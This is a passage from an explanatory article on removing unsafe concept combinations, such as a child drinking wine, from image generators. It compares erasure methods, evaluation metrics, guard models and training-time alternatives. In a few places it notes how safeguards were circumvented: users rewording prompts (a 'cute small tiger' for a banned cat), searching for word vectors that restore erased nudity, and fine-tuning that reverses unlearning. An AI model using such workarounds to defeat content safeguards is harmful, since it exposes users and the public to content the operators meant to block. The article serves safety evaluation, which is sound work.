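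The researchers also tested whether the edited model still worked in general, using 30,000 everyday images and captions from COCO, a standard dataset. FID against real photographs rose from 14.55 to 14.91, and the CLIP score fell from 30.90 to 30.74, both smaller changes than ESD and UCE caused. When the researchers compared the edited models' images with the original model's instead, FID was 1.56 for CoGFD, 2.74 for UCE and 2.98 for ESD. This comparison doesn't include the other three baselines.

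CoGFD does little harm to ordinary pictures, but the paper's sample prompts describe bathrooms, kitchens and a horse in a city. A more demanding check would be to separately score the captions that mention children or wine.

### What training doesn't protect

By definition, combination erasing should preserve the model's ability to generate an adult drinking wine, but CoGFD's loss doesn't measure this. Its second term only limits changes in the model's responses to "kid", "drink" and "wine" as separate prompts. If erasing "kids drink wine" also changes the response to "adult drinking wine", that second change doesn't affect the loss.

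Protecting "drink" may also leave the act of drinking, which connects the child to the wine, unprotected. A generator given only the word "drink" will probably produce a glass of something, with nobody drinking from it.

CoGFD kept more than 92% of shared objects and styles recognisable in the UnlearnCanvas test, but those combinations contain no action to protect.

An editor could add contrasting scenes to the second term, such as an adult drinking wine, a child drinking juice and an adult drinking juice. This would bring the training closer to the definition but make the task harder. Six prompts would have to share the allowance of 0.105 that three shared before, leaving less than 0.018 each, and the new scenes are much closer to the target than the single words are. The editor might have to raise $\alpha$ and accept more drift, and nobody seems to have measured how much.

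### What the list leaves out

CoGFD depends on its list to cover the theme. Mansi and colleagues object that it prevents unsafe images only in the scenarios its graph contains. This is slightly too harsh, because CoGFD also reduced unsafe images on prompts it hadn't trained on, though those prompts may resemble its list. A user looking for a gap might phrase prompts quite differently, and Nie and colleagues report no tests with adversarial prompts.

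The quality of the list can also vary between runs, because a language model writes it and the program randomly chooses which entries to expand. The Reviewer runs on the same model as the Generator, so the two may well miss the same things. The Generator's instructions include a worked example about children and weapons, which is also one of the ten test themes. This could give CoGFD a small advantage on that theme.

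Without the language model, the editor has to do its work, as in eval-learn's *CoGFD*, a separate implementation of the method. Its documentation warns that coverage will be poor if the user gives only the name of a theme that has no built-in list.

This implementation also uses a different loss. The first term pulls the response to each combination towards the response to an empty prompt, whereas the original loss sets no target. The second term preserves the parts. The third makes the combination shift the noise prediction in a direction less similar to those of its parts. The default weights are 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5. According to eval-learn, the ratio of the first two reflects the paper's tuning, but the paper does not use these weights and favours preservation by nine to one. Results from this software would therefore be evidence about a variant of CoGFD, not about the method that Nie and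 colleagues tested.

Even a complete list would describe the theme only in words. Nie and colleagues assume that almost every visual concept has a matching textual one, so analysing the text amounts to analysing the images. This works fairly well for underage drinking, which is easy to put into words, but less well when an image shows something the prompt doesn't mention. For example, a prompt for a noisy family celebration might produce a child with a wine glass although it mentions neither, and nothing in its wording would trigger CoGFD. ESD-x, which also edits only cross-attention, has the same weakness.

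In another case study, the list describes something other than the real target. Nie and colleagues wanted to stop the generator from producing likenesses of Mickey Mouse, Superman and Batman, so they erased "a mouse in Disney style", a young man in blue tights and a strong man with a black bat. They report that the likenesses disappeared, while concepts such as "strong man" and "black bat" largely survived. But a young man in blue tights may also be a ballet dancer or a cyclist. The combination is harmless in itself, and only some of the pictures that fit it resemble a protected character. Erasing it therefore also removes harmless pictures, as erasing "wine" does, though on a smaller scale.

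### One theme, one edited model

Each theme in these experiments needed its own round of fine-tuning. Mansi and colleagues measured about half an hour for CoGFD on one A100 graphics processor, which is little compute for a single theme. But Nie and colleagues edited a new copy of the generator for each of their ten themes and don't report a model with several themes erased. A developer who needs all ten erased in one model would have to test whether later edits undo earlier ones and whether the small losses to each concept add up. "Child" is part of at least five of the themes, so it would be the first concept to check.

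Methods that act at generation time avoid this because they don't change the weights. The goal in *GrOCE* (2025) is to have the generator work from a version of the prompt with every trace of the target concept removed whenever the prompt's meaning includes that concept, and to leave the generator's behavior unchanged for all other prompts.

GrOCE erases one concept at a time, but one could extend its rule to a combination by requiring that "child", "drinking" and "wine" all appear. Prompts about adults with wine would then pass through unchanged, which fine-tuning can't guarantee. The rule would still need a way to choose which part of an unsafe prompt to remove and to recognize when different words mean the same thing. Like other steering methods, it would also be easy to switch off in an open model.

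## How can one tell that a combination is gone?

To show that an edit has removed a child drinking wine and nothing else, a test has to establish four things:

1. The model no longer draws a child drinking wine, however the prompt words it.
2. The model still draws a child, a glass of wine and somebody drinking when a prompt asks for only one of them.
3. The model still draws each of these in other combinations, such as an adult drinking wine or a child drinking juice.
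4. The model still draws a child and wine together in a safe relation, such as a child standing next to a bottle.

Anilkumar and colleagues set much the same conditions for unlearning an unsafe relation. A test that leaves out any of these conditions can pass a bad edit. For example, a model might leave out the wine whenever a prompt mentions a child. It would still correctly draw wine alone, adults drinking wine and children drinking juice, so only a prompt for a child next to a wine bottle would reveal the damage. The tests on objects and painting styles include no similar condition.

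Testers should also compare every result with the unedited model's output. That model may already draw such scenes badly, so the edit may not be the cause of a missing bottle. Prompts alone can only show that a model avoids the combination, so a developer who releases the weights should also search for word vectors that bring it back.

### How well does CLIP distinguish relations?

The CLIP score is the cheapest way to check these conditions, but it only works if CLIP gives a clearly higher score to a caption with the right relation than to one with the wrong relation. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, tested this with 400 examples. Each has two images and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order, such as a tree in a shopping cart and a shopping cart in a tree. If $s(C, I)$ is the model's score for caption $C$ and image $I$, the model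 passes the text test when it picks the right caption for both images:

$$s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_1, I_0) \quad\text{and}\quad s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_0, I_1)$$

The image test requires the model to pick the right image for both captions, and the group test requires it to pass both the text and image tests. A model that guesses at random passes the text test a quarter of the time. It passes the group test a sixth of the time, because the two correct pairings must get the two highest of the four scores.

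| Percentage passed | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| CLIP, all 400 examples | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| CLIP, 233 relation swaps | 22.75 | 8.58 | 5.58 |
| CLIP, 141 object swaps | 34.75 | 7.80 | 6.38 |

CLIP can do worse than guessing because it may give one image the higher score whatever the caption. If its score were just a number for the image plus a number for the caption, it would fail every example, for the same reason that added scores fail with the two dinner guests and their allergies.

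Object swaps change who does what. For example, "a child drinking juice and an adult drinking wine" becomes an unsafe scene when the child and the adult change places. CLIP passed the group test on only 6.38% of object swaps, and on none of those where both images came from the same series of photographs, with similar people and backgrounds. There were at most 31 examples of this last kind, but a careful test of an edit would use closely matched pictures like these.

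Some of the failures have other causes. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of Winoground's examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. If these two sets don't overlap and CLIP failed every example in both, its group score on the remaining 68% would be 8 / 0.68, or about 12%, which is still below chance.

Winoground is also too small to support detailed conclusions about relations, according to *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). In that paper, Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduce ARO (attribution, relation and order), a much larger benchmark with one task on relations between objects, one on their attributes and two on word order. Several models scored at or below chance.

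*Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) describes the word-order tasks. The model gets an image, its real caption, and four shuffled versions of that caption. One version shuffles only the nouns and adjectives, and another shuffles only the other words. The caption with the highest similarity to the image counts as the model's answer, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Many shuffled captions are ungrammatical, and a model could reject those without using the image. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model understands relations, though failure suggests that it doesn't.

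These results come from models released by 2022, and newer encoders may do better. But Nie and colleagues and Mansi and colleagues both scored their edits with CLIP. The benchmarks are also harder than this case in one respect, because "child drinking wine" and "child beside wine" contain different words, so CLIP could partly tell them apart even if it ignored word order. A researcher could test how well CLIP distinguishes them on a few dozen photographs before relying on the score.

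If the difference is small, the score can make a successful edit look weak and an edit that removes too much look better. Suppose CLIP gives the caption "child drinking wine" a score of 31 for a picture of exactly that, 30 for a child next to a bottle and 18 for an empty street. An edit that turned every drinking child into a child next to a bottle would be a complete success, but it would lower the score by only one point. An edit that produced empty streets would lower it by 13 and appear far better. A large fall is good evidence that the combination is gone, but a poor reason to prefer one method over another.

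The score is even less useful for checking the safe relation. If the prompt is for a child next to a bottle and the model draws a child drinking from it, the score may hardly change. The score therefore can't show that an edit removed only the unsafe relation, and it could even fail to detect the unsafe picture.

### When CLIP also guides the training

Anilkumar and colleagues use cosine similarity both to make CLIP forget a relation and to measure success, though they test on reworded captions and different images. A fall in similarity shows that training had its intended effect on this number, but not how well the edited model classifies or searches for images. There may also have been little knowledge of the relation to remove. If CLIP barely distinguished a child drinking wine from a child standing near it, training could lower the similarity mainly by changing how CLIP represents the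 child or the wine.

The researchers recognise that broader tests are needed. They propose measuring classification and retrieval, and building a benchmark to check whether a generator that has unlearned a child drinking wine can still draw a child holding a wine glass. They also suggest a Relational Safety Score that would combine how well a model suppresses unsafe relations, preserves safe ones and resists attacks. Averaging the three would be risky, because a model with 100% suppression, 40% preservation and 100% resistance would score 80% despite losing most of the safe relations it was supposed to keep.

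The problem is milder in Mansi and colleagues' method, TRuST, which uses the CLIP score to choose which weights to change but doesn't directly train the model to lower it. They argue that CLIP is a natural choice because Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a CLIP text encoder. This is a sensible reason to use CLIP for finding weights, but the shared encoder is a drawback when measuring results. If it represents two relations almost identically, the generator may confuse them and the score may miss the error. Their paper also reports results from a question-based measure, which is a useful check.

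### What does the Erase-Retain Score measure?

Nie and colleagues combine erasure and preservation in a single number, the Erase-Retain Score:

$$\frac{s_{\text{cmb}}^{\text{after}} - s_{\text{cmb}}^{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{cpt}}^{\text{after}} - s_{\text{cpt}}^{\text{before}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{cmb}}$ is the average CLIP score for the combinations and $s_{\text{cpt}}$ is the average for their separate concepts. A high value means that the combinations lost much more than the concepts did. With the published averages for their method, CoGFD, the result is

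$$\frac{22.38 - 33.13}{29.75 - 31.40} = \frac{-10.75}{-1.65} \approx 6.5$$

but the paper reports 8.19 ± 3.35. Both figures can be correct if the researchers calculated a ratio for each test and then averaged the ratios. Suppose two combinations each lose 10 points, while their parts lose 1 point in one case and 3 in the other. The separate ratios are 10 and 3.3, with an average of 6.7. Dividing the average losses instead gives 10 / 2 = 5. Averaging the ratios gives more influence to cases where the parts lost very little.

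The choice affects which version of CoGFD looks best. The table compares three ranges of training timesteps.

| Timesteps | Ratio of the average losses | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 750 to 1,000 | 6.5 | 8.19 |
| 900 to 1,000 | 7.5 | 8.09 |
| 990 to 1,000 | 7.4 | 6.90 |

Nie and colleagues highlight the range 750 to 1,000, which ranks first by the reported score but last by the ratio of the averages. The differences are small compared with the spread of the results, so neither ranking means much.

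The score also has no upper limit. If a combination loses only 2 points and its parts lose 0.1, the score is 20, more than twice CoGFD's, although the model probably still draws the combination. If the parts lose 0.01, the score is 200. If the parts improve slightly, the score becomes negative, so a better result gets a lower score. When the parts lose so little, even ordinary variation can change the score considerably. With CoGFD, the parts lose 1.65, and changing that loss by 0.8 in either direction would move the score from 6.5 to 4.4 or 12.6.

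It would be better to report the two losses side by side, as the paper's tables do. But even together, they cover only the combination and its separate parts, not other combinations or safe relations.

### Questions, classifiers and people

Question-based checks can test for the relation directly. TIFA, the measure that Mansi and colleagues use, turns a prompt into questions and has a model answer them from the image. The score is the share of answers that fit the prompt. For "child drinking wine", the questions might be whether there is a child, whether there is wine, whether anyone is drinking, and whether the child is drinking the wine.

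A child next to a bottle would score 2 out of 4. The family dinner, where only the mother drinks wine, would score 3 out of 4, although it is just as harmless. The answer to the last question is therefore more useful than the total for telling whether the combination is gone. Mansi and colleagues note that prompts for a single object are expected to score 1.0, because TIFA then only checks whether the object is present.

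Researchers used TIFA for a test close to the safe-relation condition. After erasing the combination "a cat on a table" from a model, they checked its pictures of a cat, a table and a cat under the table. The same design would work for a child and a bottle, with more wordings and other combinations added.

The results are only as reliable as the model that answers the questions. It may misjudge who is drinking, or refuse to discuss a picture of a child with alcohol. It may also fail to tell red wine from grape juice, which people sometimes can't do either. The test therefore needs a rule for ambiguous drinks, such as counting any dark red drink in a wine glass as wine.

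Trained classifiers, such as the ones in UnlearnCanvas, are faster and give the same result for the same image. But separate classifiers for "child" and "wine" can't detect whether the child is drinking the wine. A classifier for that relation would need training pictures of both cases, and might still fail on the distorted images that a damaged generator produces.

People can judge the relation directly, but they are slow and may disagree about a person's age. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. For Winoground, at least ten people judged whether each caption matched each image, seeing one pair at a time. In one example, a child looks at somebody through a magnifying glass in one picture and only holds it in the other. All ten judges accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures because it was literally true of both. The question "Is a child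 drinking wine in this picture?" is less open to this kind of ambiguity.

A practical compromise is to have a vision-language model answer narrow questions about every image, and have people check all the images it flags and a random sample of the rest. For a small test, people can judge every image, as long as they don't know which model produced it.

### A small test for a child drinking wine

Seven scenes are enough to cover the four conditions:

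| Scene | What it tests | Images per model |
|---|---|---|
| Child drinking wine | Combination gone | 300 |
| Child | Part alone | 100 |
| Glass of wine | Part alone | 100 |
| Somebody drinking water | Drinking without a child or wine | 100 |
| Adult drinking wine | Other combination | 100 |
| Child drinking juice | Other combination | 100 |
| Child standing next to a bottle of wine | Safe relation | 100 |

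The 300 images of the unsafe scene should come from 30 differently worded prompts, with ten images each. Some prompts should avoid the words "child", "drinking" and "wine". Whoever writes the prompts should not have seen the list used for the edit, and should not use the language model that produced it. Using ten wordings for each harmless scene would make those results less dependent on one phrase.

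If none of the 300 images shows a child drinking wine, the true rate for similar prompts is probably below 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at about $3/n$ when there are no cases among $n$ independent images. Images from the same prompt aren't fully independent, so adding more prompt wordings is more useful than generating more images per wording.

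For the harmless scenes, 100 images from each model should be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70%. Reliably detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200. The edited model should have to pass each scene separately, so that high accuracy on water can't offset a failure to draw adults with wine.

Testing both the original and the edited model requires 1,800 images. At ten seconds per image, one person could judge them in five hours. An eighth scene, the family dinner, would be worth about another half hour because it combines a child, drinking and wine in one harmless picture.

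## Should combinations be handled by erasure at all?

Even if an edit passed every part of such a test, a health agency could no longer use the model to make a poster against underage drinking, because the poster needs the picture that the edit removed. The main objection to erasing combinations is that whether a picture is acceptable depends on who wants it and why, and the model's weights contain neither fact. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and check each request or image. Supporters of erasure reply that such a check protects nobody once users have their own copy of the model.

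### How much depends on context?

In *Moderator*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what people might want to stop an image generator from drawing. They took prompts from Reddit and a benchmark of inappropriate prompts, compared the resulting images with platform rules and national laws, and stopped when new prompts broke no new rules. This gave them 153 prompts and 24 kinds of content, from bloody scenes to falsified history.

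The rules varied a good deal. YouTube was the only platform that explicitly prohibited weapon-related content. China bans content that threatens national unity, but the United States and Britain have no similar rule. Many rules also have exceptions. Facebook restricts pictures of nude adults but allows exceptions for breastfeeding, birth, health and protest.

Researchers' own lists of unsafe combinations show the same problem. Zhang and colleagues include "child" and "arcade" among their unsafe pairs because together they can suggest underage gambling. But many children go to arcades for birthday parties, and erasing the pair would also remove pictures of those parties.

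The objection doesn't apply to pictures that no context makes acceptable, such as sexual images of children, which need no exceptions. The Internet Watch Foundation has identified more than 3,000 such images made with AI. Underage drinking falls somewhere in between, because most requests for pictures of it are probably suspect or pointless, but a few are legitimate.

### Writing the context into the edit

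Wang and colleagues' system, also called Moderator, is a compromise. An administrator writes a policy about content in context, and the system turns it into a change to the weights. A policy names a method (remove, replace or mosaic), any mix of an object, an action and a style, and a reason. For the running example it might be

`REMOVE [obj: "child", act: "drinking wine"] BECAUSE "underage drinking"`

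The program generates pictures of what the policy forbids and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them, which makes the copy better at drawing them. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives a task vector, $\tau$, a direction in which the model improves at that task. Moving the original model the opposite way makes it worse. To protect the parts, the program also computes a task vector for each of them and adds these back:

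$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + s\,(\tau_{\text{child}} + \tau_{\text{drinking wine}} - \tau_{\text{child drinking wine}})$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the edit, normally 1. If the vector for the combination were the sum of the other two, the bracket would be zero and the model wouldn't change. So, as with edits to keys and values, the effect depends on what the combination adds to its parts. But the parts are better chosen than in CoGFD. Most pictures of "drinking wine" presumably show adults, so adding that vector back should help to preserve adults with wine, which CoGFD's training doesn't directly protect.

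A language model expands each policy with synonyms, narrower terms and plain descriptions, so users can't get around the policy just by changing a word. This expansion has much the same purpose and limits as CoGFD's graph.

Moderator still can't make an exception for the health poster. An early version of its policy language had the form "moderate this when that, unless …", but the researchers dropped "unless" because exceptions easily led to conflicting policies. The BECAUSE clause explains the policy to people and doesn't limit the edit to certain uses. So "context" in Moderator means the rest of the picture, not the requester's purpose.

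Fourteen people aged 23 to 26 tried the system as administrators. Each wrote policies for four tasks and checked them against 20 test prompts per task, half of them harmless. Each policy took an average of 2.29 revisions and 2.11 minutes of writing. Passing the tests didn't guarantee a good edit. One participant replaced Einstein with a bear in pictures of him making a rude gesture, and the edited model passed all 20 tests but also drew other people as bears.

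In a second study, 32 people tried to get forbidden content out of edited models. With 15 attempts per task, 65% of them failed, and the rest needed 8.3 times as many attempts as with the original model. Some got past a ban on cats by asking for a "cute small tiger", and others got a forbidden kiss by describing it in detail. Only two of the six tasks concerned combinations (a kiss involving Einstein, and a sweaty arm), so the 65% mostly reflects single concepts. The participants also earned only one extra dollar for succeeding, and a more determined user would keep trying after 15 attempts.

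### Can unlearning tell two uses apart?

An edit would answer the objection from context if it could remove the harmful use of a concept and keep the harmless one. Kale and Harris (2026) tested this on language models in *ConceptGuard*. They collected 2,583 harmful answers about 68 dual-use concepts, such as cybersecurity and encryption. For each one, they had GPT-5 write a harmless question and answer about the same concept. The harmful answers are the forget set, and the harmless ones are the retain set. Earlier benchmarks mostly drew the two sets independently, so a model could score well without separating harmful and harmless uses of the same concept.

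The researchers first trained each model on both sets, then applied four unlearning methods. Another language model scored how harmful the answers to harmful questions were and how helpful the answers to harmless ones were, both from 0 to 1. The difference is called contextual separation:

$$\text{separation} = \text{helpfulness} - \text{harmfulness}$$

| Model | Harmfulness, Llama 8B | Helpfulness, Llama 8B | Separation, Llama 8B | Separation, Qwen 3B |
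|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Trained on both sets | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Harmless set plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Harmless set only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

RMU, which disturbs the model's internal activations on harmful text and preserves them on harmless text, did best of the four. It closed a little over half the gap between the model trained on both sets and the one that never saw the harmful set. Gradient ascent over-forgot, removing most of the helpful behavior along with the harmful. Training a fresh copy to refuse harmful requests beat every unlearning method, although Kale and Harris point out that this copy had extra examples of refusals and that their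 test doesn't show whether the harmful ability is gone.

Larger models did better. With RMU, separation rose from 0.26 to 0.53 as Qwen grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters, though separation in the original model also rose, from 0.22 to 0.38. Results also varied by concept in ways that are hard to predict. "Automation" was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

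These scores may overstate how well the methods work. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model could partly separate them by style. The test questions also come from the training answers.

The pairing carries over well to images. A child drinking wine would go in the forget set, and an adult drinking the same wine at the same table in the retain set. The scores don't carry over, and neither does the best reference model, because an image generator can compose a scene it never saw in training. A deeper difference is that a harmful and a harmless question about encryption usually have different answers, whereas an advertisement and a health poster may need exactly the same picture.

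### Judging the request or the picture

A check outside the model can use information that isn't in the picture. A company could let a health agency with a verified account make posters that it wouldn't let an anonymous user make. A prompt that merely mentions a health campaign is weaker evidence, because anyone can type those words.

Many existing filters aren't designed to catch unsafe combinations. *InGuard* (2026) describes several common filters, including Stable Diffusion's built-in one, which flags sexual content, and NudeNet, which detects nudity and body parts. Neither is designed to flag a clothed child with a glass. The filters also use different labels, so one that works for one kind of content may need adapting for another.

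Guard models, which are language or vision-language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, can in principle assess the whole scene. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could identify sets of pictures that are harmless individually but harmful together. Half of the 574 test sets were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe and unsafe sets that each system classified correctly.

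| System | Unsafe sets | Safe sets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6 | 99.3 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4 | 96.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1 | 67.3 |
| MiShield-8B | 92.0 | 90.2 |

The moderation service takes one image at a time, so it received each set pasted into a single picture. GPT-5.4's score on unsafe sets fell from 75.6% to 58.5% when it was given the sets in the same format, so the format explains part of the service's poor score but probably not most of it. Llama Guard 4, a model built specifically for safety, let nearly everything through.

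The researchers built their own model, MiShield, by training an open model with 8 billion parameters on 2,294 examples with short explanations that name the important objects and how they relate. Before this training, the open model caught 45% of the unsafe sets. The gain is large, but it may not all come from better reasoning. Image generators produced most of the unsafe sets, while the researchers describe the safe ones as collected, so MiShield could have learned some difference in appearance. It still reached accuracies of 77.9% and 83.3% on two outside collections of single images.

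*SingGuard* (2026) presents guard models that adapt to a given policy. The best of them averaged an F1 score of 0.91 on images (F1 combines the share of unsafe images a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct). But hateful memes, whose meaning often depends on picture and caption together, were the hardest category for every model tested, and none scored above 0.87 on them.

Better training data should help. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses image-editing models to change only the part of an unsafe picture that breaks a given policy, and has produced over 1,500 pairs of unsafe pictures and their edited versions. Small guard models needed fewer training examples when their data included such pairs.

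Even a good guard would raise many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are unsafe and a guard is as accurate as MiShield was in its test. It would catch 92 of the 100 but also flag about 9,750 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Ordinary requests are probably easier to recognise as safe than the ones in the test, which would improve this ratio. Blocking every flagged request would still annoy many people. An edit that damages pictures of adults with wine would also annoy people, though the damage is less visible than a blocked request.

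Hosted services have not solved the problem yet either. Zhang and colleagues sent 510 prompts for unsafe pairs to GPT-image-2 through its public interface. Their classifier flagged about 96% of the pictures containing both concepts as unsafe. OpenAI may be willing to allow some of those pictures, since the list of unsafe pairs includes children in arcades.

### Does an edit travel with the weights, and is it free?

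The first claim for erasure is correct but incomplete. An edit comes with the downloaded model, while a filter is easy to leave out, but the edit's value also depends on how hard it is to undo. Kale and Harris cite earlier work in which fine-tuning largely reversed RMU. In image generators, searching for a new word vector often brought erased nudity back, though much less often with ReCARE. An edit is therefore harder to remove than a filter that can be switched off, but it isn't permanent.

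The evidence for Moderator doesn't help here. Wang and colleagues assume that users can only send prompts, as on a company's server or a child's phone under parental control, and none of their 32 participants had access to the weights. A filter would also stay in place in that setting, and Wang and colleagues describe Moderator as an addition to filters.

The second claim is that an edit adds no computation at run time. This is true of methods that leave the network the same size, but the editing itself takes computing time. Moderator took up to 16 minutes to edit Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 30 minutes for the larger SDXL. If a guard model takes half a second per image, half an hour of editing uses as much computing time as 3,600 checks, which a popular service would run very quickly. So erasure uses less computing time than a guard model if the policy rarely changes. If the policy changes every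 week, or differs between countries, somebody has to edit, test and store several versions of the model.

Checks are also getting faster. A filter for finished images can run only after generation ends. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes a method that applies simple linear classifiers to what classifier-free guidance already computes, and stops generating unsafe images early. It cut the generation time of intercepted images by more than 60% in all five generators tested. A linear score with a threshold could in principle detect a child and wine together, but it could not easily distinguish who is holding the glass.

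For a company that keeps its model on its own servers, neither claim is a strong reason to erase a combination that has legitimate uses, because a check is easier to correct and can make exceptions. For published weights, there is almost no alternative to an imperfect edit, which makes most sense for combinations that nobody has a good reason to draw.

### How long can the list get?

An edit also has to work alongside other edits to the same model. Wang and colleagues compared three ways to apply six policies at once. Adding all the task vectors suppressed the forbidden content but damaged everything else. Averaging them preserved everything else but hardly suppressed anything, because it reduced each vector to a sixth of its strength. Their solution keeps the largest 20% of the values in each vector, chooses the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the values with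 that sign.

In tests with up to 20 policies, this method kept the forbidden content suppressed, but images of unrelated things got worse as the number of policies rose. Twenty is far below the 294 phrases that Nie and colleagues' word lists give for underage drinking alone, although each policy can cover more than one phrase. CoGFD has the further problem that its graph covers only some of the ways to express a theme.

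Zhang and colleagues used default settings to test nine ways of suppressing unsafe pairs in SDXL, including ESD, UCE, RECE and CoGFD. They conclude that erasure gives only local protection and can make the model worse at generating safe concepts. This agrees with the other evidence, though better settings might have improved some results.

Adding a line to a guard model's written policy is much easier than editing the generator, and it can't damage the generator. But the guard still has to apply the line correctly, and the detector that Zhang and colleagues trained did clearly worse on pairs that weren't in its training data. Even so, an edit to the generator may have no effect at all on a pair it wasn't made to cover.

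### Keeping the content out from the start

A third option is to prevent the unwanted ability from forming in the main part of the model. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, train a generator with separate branches in its attention layers. For a picture of the Joker with a handgun, the unsafe branch receives the text "object_1 is the Joker. object_2 is a handgun." The shared branch receives a description of the same scene that mentions only object_1 and object_2. Each branch adds its own change to the unfinished picture $x$:

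$$x \leftarrow x + \Delta x_{\text{shared}} + \Delta x_{\text{unsafe}}$$

After training, the developer deletes the unsafe branch. The shared branch should by then have learned about lighting, poses and composition from the unsafe pictures, but not what the Joker looks like.

The researchers tested this on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images, with 11 restricted categories that covered 38% of the data. When prompted for restricted content, an ordinary model drew it 56.4% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a model trained only on the safe data and 13.3% for the new model. On one benchmark, the new model regained about 60% of the quality lost by training only on safe data, and on another it regained just under 30%.

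A smaller experiment treated 869 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as unsafe and kept the dogs and a few related classes. UCE reduced the share of images with recognisable unsafe objects from 67% to 7%, but a score for how well safe images matched their prompts fell from 0.68 to 0.31. With the new method, the share was 0% and the score was 0.63. For long lists of things known in advance, this looks like a clear improvement over editing the model afterwards.

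This method doesn't transfer easily to combinations. Children and infants are one of the 11 restricted categories, so the model is meant not to draw children at all. A developer could restrict only pictures of children drinking wine, but the shared branch would still learn about children, wine and drinking from the other pictures. Sundara Rajan and colleagues also want the model to combine what it has learned in new ways. In one test, it drew dogs made of bronze and algae, materials that were rare in its safe training data, much better than the model trained only on safe data. A generator that can combine bronze and a dog for the first time can probably also combine a child and a glass of wine.
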